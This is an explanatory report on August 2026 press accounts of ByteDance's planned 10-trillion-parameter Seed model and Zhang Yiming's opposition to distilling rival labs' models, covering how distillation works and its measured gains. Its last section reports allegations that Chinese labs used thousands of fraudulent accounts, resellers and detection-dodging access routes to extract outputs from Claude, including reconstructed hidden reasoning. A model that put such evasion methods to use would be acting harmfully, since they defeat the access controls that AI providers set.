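# ByteDance's reported instruction to build a 10-trillion-parameter model without copying Western labs

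## What did the August 2026 reports say about ByteDance's model?

In early August 2026, the press reported that ByteDance, the Chinese internet company that owns TikTok, was working on a language model with perhaps 10 trillion parameters, far larger than any that a Chinese developer had released. The reports also said that Zhang Yiming, who co-founded the company, had told its researchers not to build it by copying rivals. ByteDance had not announced the model or the instruction.

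ByteDance's AI research division is called Seed, as are its language models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarized Bloomberg's reporting in *消息称字节跳动发力智能体赛道，计划推出类似Meta Muse的AI助手* (2026) and put Seed's staff at about 1,000 researchers and engineers. Wu Yonghui, whom Zhang hired from Google DeepMind in 2025, leads them. Most people encounter Seed's work through Doubao, a chatbot that had 419 million monthly users in September 2026, more than any other AI app in China, according to QuestMobile data in *豆包死磕“10万亿”*, an article on the Chinese technology and business site 钛媒体. Companies can also buy access to the models from ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine.

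### Parameters, tokens and the stages of training

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its parameters are numbers inside the function that start out more or less random and that training repeatedly adjusts in small steps to improve the predictions. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. It roughly indicates how much the model could store, but it is a poor guide to quality, since a large model trained on bad data can perform worse than a smaller one trained on good data.

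The pieces of text are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model is trained on trillions of tokens to predict each one from those before it. Developers track the average error, or "loss", which should fall as training continues. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers make the model usable by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and then applying reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program or a person scores the model's attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

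Most very large models use a design called mixture-of-experts. The developer splits much of the network into many sub-networks, called "experts", and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. If a model with 10 trillion parameters uses 3% of them for each token, 300 billion are active. Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so the model does about as much work per token as an ordinary model with 300 billion parameters. It still needs enough memory to hold all 10 trillion.

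Every model size in the August coverage is a total parameter count. ByteDance's model is very probably a mixture-of-experts, since the company has built a training system specifically for such models. Without a count of active parameters, the 10 trillion figure is not enough to determine what the model would cost to train or run.

Outsiders may be unable to verify the new model's size even after a release, because ByteDance keeps most of its models closed, meaning it sells access without publishing the parameters. With a closed model, outsiders have to trust the developer's figure or guess. ByteDance's exceptions include the Seed-OSS series of 2025, which are open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters and check their size.

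### The Financial Times story

The *Financial Times* reported on 7 August 2026 that ByteDance was "at an early stage" of training a model with "as many as 10tn parameters", citing three people with knowledge of the matter. One of them said the model was in pre-training, which typically takes three to six months, and that fine-tuning and release would follow if all went well. The exact size would be settled later. The newsletter OODA Loop reprinted the opening of the report in *ByteDance targets mega AI model nearing Anthropic’s Mythos*, but later retellings loosened the wording.

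Three sources gave the model's size and, judging by the wording, one gave the schedule. All are anonymous. Reuters could not verify the story, and ByteDance did not immediately comment. It had not responded when the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 published *曝字节训10亿参数大模型，或超Mythos 5，张一鸣、梁汝波先后发声* (2026) shortly before midnight that day. (The headline gives the size as 1 billion parameters, evidently a misprint, since the article says 10 trillion.) Overstating the size was more common. The Next Web's *ByteDance is training a 10-trillion-parameter model to chase the frontier* changed "as many as" to "around", which turned an upper limit into an estimate.

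The *Financial Times* account seems odd because it describes a model that is already in pre-training but has no settled size. Developers normally fix the number of layers and experts, and therefore the number of parameters, before a full pre-training run begins. ByteDance may be planning to enlarge the model partway through, for instance by duplicating experts and letting the copies diverge. It may instead have been running smaller trial versions, which labs use to predict how a large run will behave before committing to it. In that case, "early stage" would mean that the full run had not begun, and 10 trillion would be the top of a range that Seed was still exploring. No public information shows which explanation is right.

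### How large 10 trillion is

Trillion-parameter models were fairly new in China. Alibaba was among the first there to pass one trillion, with a preview model in September 2025, and DeepSeek followed with V4 in late April 2026, as Chang (2026) reported in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*. By August the largest released Chinese model was Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The table compares the reported sizes of ByteDance's model with those of K3, its nearest Chinese rival and two models from the American company Anthropic.

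| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | Press reports of a released model |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | Open-weight release, July 2026 |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | about 5 trillion | Industry estimate |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | about 8 trillion | Industry estimate |
| Unnamed Seed model | ByteDance | above 5 trillion | LatePost's sources |
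| Unnamed Seed model | ByteDance | up to 10 trillion | *Financial Times*' three sources |

At its upper limit, the ByteDance model would be about 3.6 times the size of K3 and 4.2 times the size of Qwen3.8-Max. The comparison with Anthropic is much less certain because Anthropic publishes no parameter counts. The figures of 8 and 5 trillion are industry estimates that the *Financial Times* repeated, as the Chinese portal 凤凰网科技 noted in *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026). Chang, writing in June, had said only "trillions" for either model. Headlines about ByteDance overtaking Mythos therefore compare the maximum size in an unfinished plan with an outside estimate.

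ByteDance was not the only company building larger models. According to 智东西, industry insiders told the *Financial Times* that several Chinese labs were training models of about Fable 5's size, and that ByteDance's plan was close to the most aggressive among them. In the United States, Elon Musk's xAI had tripled the base of its Grok model from 500 billion parameters to 1.5 trillion, and Musk was talking about 6 trillion for the next one. If the other Chinese projects work out, K3 will not stay at the top of the Chinese list for long, whatever ByteDance does.

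### LatePost's earlier figure

The Chinese business publication 晚点LatePost reported on the evening of 6 August, before the *Financial Times*, that ByteDance was discussing a model of more than 5 trillion parameters. Its article, *“大力出奇迹”！报道：字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，争取领先位置*, said the people in charge were Xiang Liang, the head of a group called Seed Foundation, working with Shen Ke, who runs pre-training data for the language models. It also warned that the plan was at an early stage and that the model might never be released. Most of the English coverage lacks this warning.

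LatePost gives the better account of the motive. Seed had a poor first half of 2026 in language models. Seed 2.0, released in mid-February, drew a limited response. At almost the same time, the Chinese lab Zhipu released GLM-5, which the market saw as the first Chinese model comparable to Anthropic's Opus series. Kimi K3 followed in July, and several outside evaluations placed it close to the leading closed models abroad. People at ByteDance told LatePost that Seed's teams had been rethinking their approach, and that this was one reason for the new plan. Seed would raise its parameter count to several times that of its competitors in one step, instead of chasing them at existing sizes. A person close to Seed compared the plan to a gamble.

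The company had succeeded with a similar bet before. In 2025 Seed's video team put more money and computing power into pre-training on the standard architecture, although most developers of video models believed this would bring little further improvement. The resulting model, Seedance 2.0, was widely regarded as the best video model in the world soon after its launch in February 2026. It is a limited precedent, however, because it has 200 billion parameters, a fiftieth of 10 trillion, and its core algorithm team had little more than ten people. LatePost cautioned that a language model on the planned scale would require a different level of systems engineering, far more data and close cooperation between departments.

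The two reported sizes are compatible, since any model between 5 and 10 trillion parameters would fit both "more than 5 trillion" and "as many as 10 trillion." LatePost's lower figure also seems cautious. Its report described the model as "several times" the size of the competition, but a model of exactly 5 trillion parameters would be only 1.8 times the size of K3. To match that description, the planned model would have to be well above 5 trillion parameters, nearer to the figure in the *Financial Times*.

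The reports are harder to reconcile on how far the project had progressed. LatePost described a model under discussion, while the *Financial Times*, hours later, described one already in pre-training. Perhaps the sources were describing different moments, or LatePost's were further from the work. The trial-run reading would also explain the mismatch, since a lab can train early versions while its managers are still debating how large the final model should be and whether to build it. There is little support for a third possibility, that there were two separate projects, because Chinese outlets treated the reports as being about one model from the first day.

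### Where the project stood in December 2026

By 7 December 2026, ByteDance had not released the model, named it or confirmed its size, and no report of a cancellation had appeared. On 20 August, TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) still described the plan as early and officially unannounced. In November, when Bloomberg reported on a meeting at which Zhang addressed the AI staff, the 10 trillion figure in IT之家's summary still came from the *Financial Times*. Coverage over those three months had often repeated the figure without adding a new source for it.

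The nearest thing to an official confirmation came on 3 December, when Zhu Wenjia, a Seed manager responsible for post-training, spoke at a ByteDance scholarship ceremony. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026), a summary published that day, reported Zhu as saying that the next generation of Seed models must have markedly more parameters. In the slightly softer version that ByteDance published, reproduced in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (王, 2026), the company wants to concentrate its limited resources so that the next base model "can be larger". Zhu gave no figure or date, but did say that pre-training loss on Seed's internal models had fallen fairly fast during 2026, so large training runs of some kind were under way. These remarks support the direction of the August reports but not the 10-trillion figure, because a model of 4 trillion parameters might fit them equally well.

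Two other ByteDance releases are easy to confuse with this one. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) is about a video model. Doubao 2.2 is a language model, but it belongs to the current generation. ByteDance had planned to release it in August, then delayed it for more pre-training and post-training, hoping for clearly better coding and use of software tools. According to IT之家's *消息称字节跳动豆包大模型2.2将推迟发布，原计划8月推出* (2026), Seed was continuing to work on the very large model at the same time and could not make its existing products wait for it. By early December, 钛媒体 reported, version 2.2 was more than three months late, and the latest major version was still Doubao 2.1, from June.

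The lack of news about the large model in December was no sign of trouble. If pre-training had only just begun in early August and took the usual three to six months, it would end between early November 2026 and early February 2027, with post-training still to come. If the August work was only a series of trial runs, training of the full model began later.

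## Who told ByteDance's researchers not to copy, and what was ruled out?

The instruction goes back to an all-hands meeting of Seed in late July 2026, where Zhang Yiming spoke against distillation (training one company's model on the outputs of another's). No account sourced to ByteDance employees has Zhang telling researchers to avoid American designs or methods, or mentioning a 10-trillion-parameter model. Both ideas seem to have entered the story later, as other outlets retold it.

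### The July meeting

晚点LatePost reported on 6 August that the meeting had taken place two weeks earlier, around 23 July. Zhang is no longer ByteDance's chief executive (Liang Rubo is), and he had rarely spoken at Seed's meetings before.

The American technology publication The Information first reported Zhang's remarks, citing two ByteDance employees. 杨 (2026), in *消息称张一鸣反对通过蒸馏手段来提升字节 AI 模型能力*, summarized its report on the Chinese site DoNews on 6 August. According to the employees, other managers were explaining why ByteDance would not use distillation to get ahead when Zhang, who had been silent, joined in. He said the company would not use distillation as a shortcut, even if that left it behind its Chinese competitors for now. He added that ByteDance "should be willing to sacrifice some short-term gains for longer-term ...", but did not explain what the goals were.

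That sentence has probably been translated several times, since Zhang presumably spoke Chinese, The Information publishes in English, and 杨 put the words back into Chinese. The gist is likely to be right, but the exact wording is weak evidence of what Zhang said.

The managers were already defending a refusal to distil before Zhang spoke, so he was putting a founder's authority behind an existing position. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) dates the policy to 2023. Seed's staff had long argued about whether to drop it, and after July they knew where Zhang stood. "Instruction" is a fair word for this, as long as it does not suggest a new order.

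LatePost gave a fuller account of the meeting, citing its own unnamed sources. In its account, Zhang convened the meeting with Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed, and distillation was one of several topics. Zhang told staff not to be too anxious, since training large models is hard. He said he could accept Seed's models trailing the industry for a while, but wanted the team to aim for the upper limit of intelligence and a place in the world's top tier. He called coding a key direction but warned Seed not to build its whole agenda around it, because there were bigger opportunities elsewhere.

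This is hard to reconcile with the account in which Zhang broke his silence to make one point. Perhaps the two employees The Information cited described only the exchange about distillation, while LatePost's sources described everything Zhang said that day. In both accounts, he holds the same view of distillation and tolerates a period behind competitors. The accounts are not fully independent, though. LatePost credited The Information for the statement that ByteDance would refuse the shortcut even if that meant falling behind domestic rivals, so LatePost's repetition of it is not a second confirmation.

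The best-known wording comes from a Beijing News report, *张一鸣：字节seed不会依赖AI蒸馏技术改进模型* (罗, 2026), published at 13:54 on 6 August. 罗 cited a ByteDance insider, who said Zhang Yiming had described building models as requiring long-termism and "delayed gratification", rather than using "other people's outputs" to gain a momentary place on the leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by test score or users' votes. 罗 gave all this as indirect speech, so some of the phrasing may be the insider's.

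The insider spoke to Beijing News about three hours after the leak began to circulate, and the wording is flattering, so the insider may well have had the company's approval. The article doesn't confirm this. The report did include details missing from 杨's summary of The Information, which suggests that the insider knew more than the morning's news. One report relied on two employees, another on this insider and a third on LatePost's own sources, so there is little reason to doubt that Zhang made the remarks.

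### Which kinds of distillation the rule covers

"Distillation" means training one model on another's outputs, and labs commonly use their own large models this way to train smaller, cheaper ones. Zhang was talking about distilling other companies' models, but the August coverage mixed this narrower meaning with the general one. 智东西 explained the term as compressing a large model into a smaller, faster one. Taken literally, that definition would mean Zhang opposed a routine way of making Seed's own products cheaper to run, and no source reports this.

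TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026) used a similar definition, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. This definition fits the planned model badly, because a model of 10 trillion parameters would have few if any larger models to learn from. Seed could still train it on the answers of a smaller rival model that was better at coding. Whether that breaks the no-distillation rule depends on who owns the model that produced the training data, not on the model's size.

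TechNode was more careful about the scope, noting that the report it was relaying did not describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation. That report was a Chinese summary by IT之家, so the caution applies to a second-hand text, but it is sound because all the firm evidence concerns Seed. ByteDance has other teams that build on language models, and it is unclear whether the same rule applies to them.

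Beijing News gave the most specific account of the ban's scope. According to 罗, ByteDance strictly forbids distilling open-source models and has tightened the restriction internally with measures that include API checks. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another, and it is the usual way to query a model that runs on someone else's servers. The company could therefore log its employees' requests to outside models and look for signs of bulk collection, such as very large numbers of similar prompts.

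Such checks work better for closed models than for open ones. To distil Claude, Anthropic's family of models, a researcher has to send requests over the network, where ByteDance can see them. If an open-weight model runs on ByteDance's own machines, no request leaves the company. ByteDance would then have to enforce the ban by routing all internal use of such models through a monitored gateway or by inspecting what its computing clusters are running. It may do so, but the article mentions only API checks "and other means", which is too vague to judge how tight the enforcement is.

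The ban on open-source models kept Seed's researchers from copying Chinese labs, which a policy aimed only at American labs would have allowed. Most of the strong open-weight models that tempted them were Chinese. According to 杨's summary, employees told The Information that the internal argument about distillation flared up each time a powerful new Chinese open model appeared. 杨 also describes ByteDance as the only major AI company in China whose language models are nearly all proprietary, so Seed was surrounded by domestic competitors whose models anyone could download.

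A more specific version of the claim names Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Beijing News did not mention K3, and it is unclear which outlet did so first. The claim is a reasonable inference, because K3 is a rival's open-weight model and so falls within the ban the insider described. But it should not be treated as a separately reported fact, and there is no good evidence that Zhang singled out K3 at the July meeting.

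The August reports leave unclear whether ByteDance counts either of two cases as distillation. A lab can use a rival's model to grade its own model's answers without training directly on the rival's text. It can also take in such text by accident, because the web pages it collects for pre-training now include a lot of chatbot writing. The answer would make a real difference to how independent ByteDance's models are, but none of the people who described the rule to reporters is known to have addressed it.

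### How "do not distil" became "do not imitate"

The wording changed as outlets repeated the story, including how strict the rule sounded. *ByteDance founder shuns AI distillation, wary of more US scrutiny* (Hess, 2026) appeared on the Taiwanese technology site DIGITIMES that afternoon, between the Beijing News and LatePost reports. The table lists the main versions in order, with times converted to Beijing time.

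| Account | Published | Wording of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The Information, as 杨 relayed it | 6 August, 10:43 | ByteDance will not treat distillation as a shortcut |
| TechNode | 6 August, 13:38 | Seed "would not rely on AI distillation" |
| 罗 | 6 August, 13:54 | Seed will not rely on distillation, and distilling open-source models is strictly forbidden |
| Hess | 6 August, 15:48 | ByteDance "would not use distillation to train its AI models" |
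| 晚点LatePost | 6 August, 20:52 | Zhang opposes distillation, which copies abilities that Claude already has |
| Stan | 7 August, 16:43 | Zhang "forbade" researchers to distil rival models |

A team that does not "rely on" distillation might still use some, whereas a team whose founder "forbade" it may not use any. The wording became stricter partly through retelling, but the insider's "strictly forbidden" had already been published by early afternoon on the first day. The stricter wording is probably closer to the policy inside Seed, and the softer wording to what Zhang said aloud.

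Hess's headline also added a motive, fear of American scrutiny, that 杨, 罗 and LatePost do not attribute to Zhang in their reports of his remarks. It may still be a good explanation of the policy.

The bigger change was in what the rule prohibited. A ban on distillation closes off one source of training data, but Seed's engineers could still adopt a better training method from an American lab's paper. A ban on imitating American developers would forbid that too. It would be nearly impossible to obey, because Google researchers published the transformer, the basic design of almost all current language models, in 2017, and much of the later work on mixture-of-experts models also came from American companies.

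ByteDance has shown no sign of such a ban, and its staff seem to have remained free to draw on rivals' people, products and ideas. According to LatePost, Zhang personally recruited Guo Daya, a core researcher at DeepSeek, to lead the training of Seed's coding models. A company that hires a competitor's expert normally expects to benefit from what that expert knows. On 6 August, the day the distillation story reached the Chinese press, Liang Rubo admitted to ByteDance's staff that its Doubao models were not outstanding at coding. He mentioned Anthropic's Claude Code as an example, according to 智东西's summary of Caixin's report on the meeting. In November IT之家, summarizing Bloomberg, reported that ByteDance was planning an AI assistant similar to Meta's Muse.

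Two passages in LatePost's article may help explain how the broader version arose. In the first, Zhang objects that distillation amounts to copying what Claude can already do, so Seed could get closer and closer to it but would struggle to overtake it. Claude is an American product, so a reader could easily conclude that he objected to copying Americans. When 智东西 retold the passage a day later, it left Claude out and wrote only of copying "existing abilities". That wording fits better with a rule that also covers Chinese models, but it is vaguer about what was banned.

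The other passage comes closest to an instruction to find an original approach. Zhang praised Seedance, ByteDance's video model, as distinctive in the market and technically ahead, and encouraged Seed to make models with their own character rather than follow the established routes of leading models. This encouragement did not single out American labs, and LatePost listed it separately from Zhang's comments on distillation.

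His choice of Seedance shows that he had a modest kind of originality in mind, in which a developer can borrow an architecture if it makes a different bet about where to put its effort. Seedance 2.0 uses the diffusion transformer, a standard design that researchers at Berkeley and New York University introduced in 2022. The team stood out for its bet on heavier pre-training.

Other outlets replaced distillation with broader terms. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *From TikTok to Frontier AI* presented the rule as a call for independent development, citing Reuters and the Shanghai news site The Paper. In December, Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* used "independent development" even more broadly, in a sentence about pre-training the Seed-OSS models on Chinese-made chips. There, independence could mean not using rivals' outputs, not using foreign hardware,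 or both. A lab could easily do one without the other, for instance by training only on its own data with American chips.

The least direct claim is that ByteDance told its researchers to pursue an original approach instead of imitating American developers. It is associated with an account of the *Financial Times* story by the Indian news channel WION. It is unclear exactly what WION said, or whether the *Financial Times* published anything equivalent. The claim could be a loose paraphrase of the distillation ban, a reworking of Zhang's praise for Seedance, or a mixture of the two. It is much weaker evidence than the reports of 6 August because no source inside ByteDance supports it.

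### Whether the rule was about the 10-trillion-parameter model

The *Financial Times* reported on the model on 7 August, a day after the distillation story spread through the Chinese press. That afternoon, 凤凰网科技 published a fairly detailed Chinese summary covering the model's size and stage of training, the estimates for Anthropic's models, and ByteDance's ambition to overtake American labs. The summary doesn't mention Zhang, distillation or any instruction to researchers. Asharq Al-Awsat carried Reuters' version under the title *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale*. That version compared the model with earlier Chinese ones, including Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which have 1.6 trillion parameters each.

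The *Financial Times* may still have mentioned Zhang's remarks, since a summary can leave things out, but their absence from the summary suggests that they were not central to the story. If the three people who described the model had also said that Zhang wanted it built without copying, a summary of that length would probably have included it.

LatePost had covered both subjects in one article before the *Financial Times* story appeared. The article, published on 6 August, opened with the plan for a model of more than 5 trillion parameters, then described the July meeting as background on Seed's difficulties and the founder's support for the team. LatePost did not report that Zhang had discussed the large model at the meeting, or that he had made a ban on distillation one of the conditions for building it.

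On 7 August, the introduction to Bada (2026), *ByteDance prépare un modèle géant pour rattraper Anthropic*, on the French technology site Clubic, tied the policy more closely to the project. It said ByteDance had only just ruled out the shortcut that would have made the project easier, and described an unexpected change of strategy. But Stan's article, published four minutes earlier, dated the policy to 2023. Outsiders only heard about it in the summer of 2026.

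Just before midnight in Beijing, 智东西 combined the *Financial Times*, LatePost and Caixin reports in one article. It repeated Zhang's willingness to fall behind domestic competitors for a time. LatePost had attributed that detail to The Information, but within two days of the original report, 智东西 left The Information off its source list. Anyone who started from this article could reasonably have assumed that the model and the ban came from the same reporting.

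ByteDance's rule against distilling rivals' models very probably applies to the 10-trillion-parameter model, because Seed is building it, the reported policy covers Seed's language models in general, and no source mentions an exception. But that is an inference from a general policy. The rule applied to models of any size, and as far as the evidence shows, it did not depend on this project.

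## How does a lab learn from a rival's model, and what does it gain?

Distillation began as a way of shrinking models. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google, described training small networks to reproduce the outputs of larger ones that were too slow and costly to put into products. Researchers call the model that supplies the outputs the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. The student is usually smaller than the teacher, but it doesn't have to be.

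The Google team had both models on its own machines. A Chinese lab that wants to learn from Claude cannot access Claude's parameters, so it has to use a cruder version of the method.

### With access to the teacher's probabilities

At each position in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". In ordinary training, the student model is given only the next word in the document, "Canberra". A teacher model might put 90% on Canberra, 7% on Sydney, 2% on Melbourne and the last 1% on everything else. From these probabilities, the student can also learn that Sydney is a much more reasonable mistake than "banana".

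The classic loss combines the two signals:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,H(y,p) + \alpha\,\tau^2 \sum_i q_i^{\tau} \log\frac{q_i^{\tau}}{p_i^{\tau}}$$

- $L$ is the loss, the number that training tries to reduce.
- $y$ is the correct next token and $p$ is the student's set of probabilities. $H(y,p)$ is the ordinary cross-entropy, which here equals $-\log p(y)$. It is about 0.69 if the student gives Canberra 50%, and about 0.11 if it gives 90%.
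- $q$ is the teacher's set of probabilities. The sum runs over every token $i$ in the vocabulary. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, which is zero when they agree exactly and grows as they differ.
- $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight goes to matching the teacher.
- $\tau$ is the temperature. A model first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each token, then turns the scores into probabilities with $p_i^{\tau} = e^{z_i/\tau} / \sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}$. Raising $\tau$ above 1 flattens the distribution, so differences among the unlikely tokens count for more. It also weakens the training signal from the sum by roughly $\tau^2$, and the factor in front makes up for that.

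To compute the sum, a developer needs the teacher's probabilities at every position and a vocabulary that both models share. A lab distilling its own model has both. A lab that runs an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 on its own machines can also get the probabilities, but it would have to reconcile K3's vocabulary with its own. By banning the distillation of open models, ByteDance gave up this richer form of the method as well as the cruder one.

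Labs routinely distill their own models, and nobody in the dispute objects to this. Anthropic accepts the practice as legitimate in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as saying that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation. In the same week, Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of the illegitimate kind.

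### With access only to text

A customer of a closed model generally gets back text and little else. To learn from it, a lab assembles prompts that exercise some ability it wants, such as fixing bugs, and sends them to the rival's model. It throws out bad answers, for instance code that fails its tests, and fine-tunes its own model on the rest. The loss is the ordinary one, with the teacher's answer in place of a human document:

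$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(a_t \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the tokens of the answer. Training raises the probability the student gives each token in turn.

This loses most of the information in the probabilities. The student gets only one sampled token at each position, and in the example above Melbourne would appear about once in every 50 samples on average. With unlimited samples, the student could in principle recover the whole distribution, because its average loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the teacher's. But even an answer of a few dozen tokens has so many possible continuations that a lab will see most of them at most once.

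Hidden reasoning is probably the more serious loss. Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and the developers of closed models usually hide or summarize it. A model can learn little about how to solve a hard problem from the final answer alone. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Text produced this way may be useful for training even if it differs from the working that led to the original answer.

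Anthropic also reported that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which provided scores for reinforcement learning, and that labs use such access to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that the grading mattered much. There were few samples, and Lambert thinks DeepSeek more likely used them to get its own grading model started or to run a small experiment. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, so using the strongest American models as graders throughout would be too expensive.

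Researchers used to be open about distilling text from rivals' models. *反蒸馏* (胡说成理, 2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅, recalls three projects from 2023. Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. A Berkeley-led team trained Vicuna on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and Microsoft trained its 13-billion-parameter Orca on GPT-4's step-by-step explanations. The essay points out that nobody called Stanford an attacker. That is a fair point about the technique, but the lab's nationality isn't the only difference in the later cases. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it alleges that commercial competitors used thousands of fraudulent accounts to get access anyway.

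### How much the student improves

In its January 2025 report on R1, its reasoning model, DeepSeek compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen family. It put one copy through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems, without a teacher model. It fine-tuned another copy, without reinforcement learning, on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had generated. The table gives each model's accuracy on a single attempt at a high-school mathematics contest (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

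| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 32B after fine-tuning on R1's data | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Copying the teacher, R1, worked much better than learning without one and took far less computing power, not counting what was used to build R1. It closed 78% of the gap to R1 in mathematics but only 43% in science, and the student scored below R1 on every test. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that pushing past the existing limits might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Zhang Yiming's worry about getting closer to Claude without overtaking it is roughly the same.

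DeepSeek's conditions for distillation were good because it had R1's complete reasoning, which a lab querying Claude does not get, and the student model was small. A base model with trillions of parameters would probably start out much stronger, so a teacher model would have less to add.

Etash Guha and colleagues compared teacher models in *OpenThoughts*, published in June 2025. They ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a set of reasoning examples, changing one step at a time. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on their final set of 1.2 million examples scored 53% on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, 15 percentage points above the model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. QwQ-32B, an open-weight model about a twentieth the size of R1, was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 did better on some of the tests the team cared about.

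If this holds for larger students, a lab without access to the best American models loses less than one might expect. Lambert makes a similar argument. The teams that built OpenThoughts and Olmo, a fully open model that used OpenThoughts data, have struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest available teachers, and a smaller, unexpected model often works best. Good open-weight teachers, which ByteDance's rule also excludes, would then be enough for many purposes.

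Lambert thinks most of the benefit of distillation comes in fine-tuning and late pre-training. A typical distillation set has had about a million prompts. Distillation helps most when a lab enters an area where it is far behind, such as the research-level physics problems of the CritPt benchmark, because a few good solutions give later training something to build on. The lab still has to do a great deal of work afterward, generating and filtering more data and running long stretches of reinforcement learning. Labs have scaled up reinforcement learning so much that Lambert thinks distillation now accounts for a shrinking share of final performance. This is an expert's judgment rather than a measurement. The R1 and OpenThoughts experiments don't show whether it is right, because they used small models and predate most of the scaling.

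### What American companies and officials alleged

According to 胡说成理, OpenAI told a US House committee in mid-February 2026 that DeepSeek had evaded its safeguards to distil GPT models. On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic made the largest single accusation in a letter to two senators dated 10 June, which attributed over 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba, as reported in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

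These figures are easier to judge as amounts of text. The table converts them to tokens, at an assumed 2,000 per exchange (prompt and answer combined), and compares the results with a pre-training run of 50 trillion tokens.

| Lab | Alleged exchanges | Tokens at 2,000 each | Share of a 50-trillion-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.0006% |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 0.014% |
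| MiniMax | over 13 million | 26 billion | 0.052% |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 57.6 billion | 0.115% |

At 2,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February total come to 32 billion tokens, or 0.064% of the run. Long coding sessions could easily average ten times as many tokens, which would raise the share to 0.64%. That is still too little to pre-train a large model, but fine-tuning needs far less data. A million good examples make a full fine-tuning set, so MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges would have been plenty, and DeepSeek's 150,000 a modest supplement.

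The text would also have been cheap. Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens in 2025 for output from its mid-range Sonnet models, so 32 billion tokens would have cost $480,000. That is a small fraction of the cost of a training run for a lab spending tens of millions of dollars on one.

Outsiders largely have to trust Anthropic's counts, since it holds the logs. The company said it traced the traffic through network addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That is fairly specific evidence of who was connected to the accounts, but weaker evidence that every exchange was for training. Anthropic says the resellers mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, and Chinese programmers who can't buy Claude directly have an ordinary reason to use a reseller. The Alibaba figure works out to about 26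 exchanges per account per day, which would not be unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic bases its case on the pattern across accounts, which sent huge numbers of near-identical prompts aimed at the same few abilities.

Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion because it supports US export controls on advanced chips. In February it argued that Chinese progress depended in significant part on distillation and therefore did not show that the controls had failed. Its logs may still be accurate, but a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much any model improved.

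On 22 July the US government repeated the accusation. Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, using an internal platform that switched between access routes to avoid detection, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. Within hours Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and of adding Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology.

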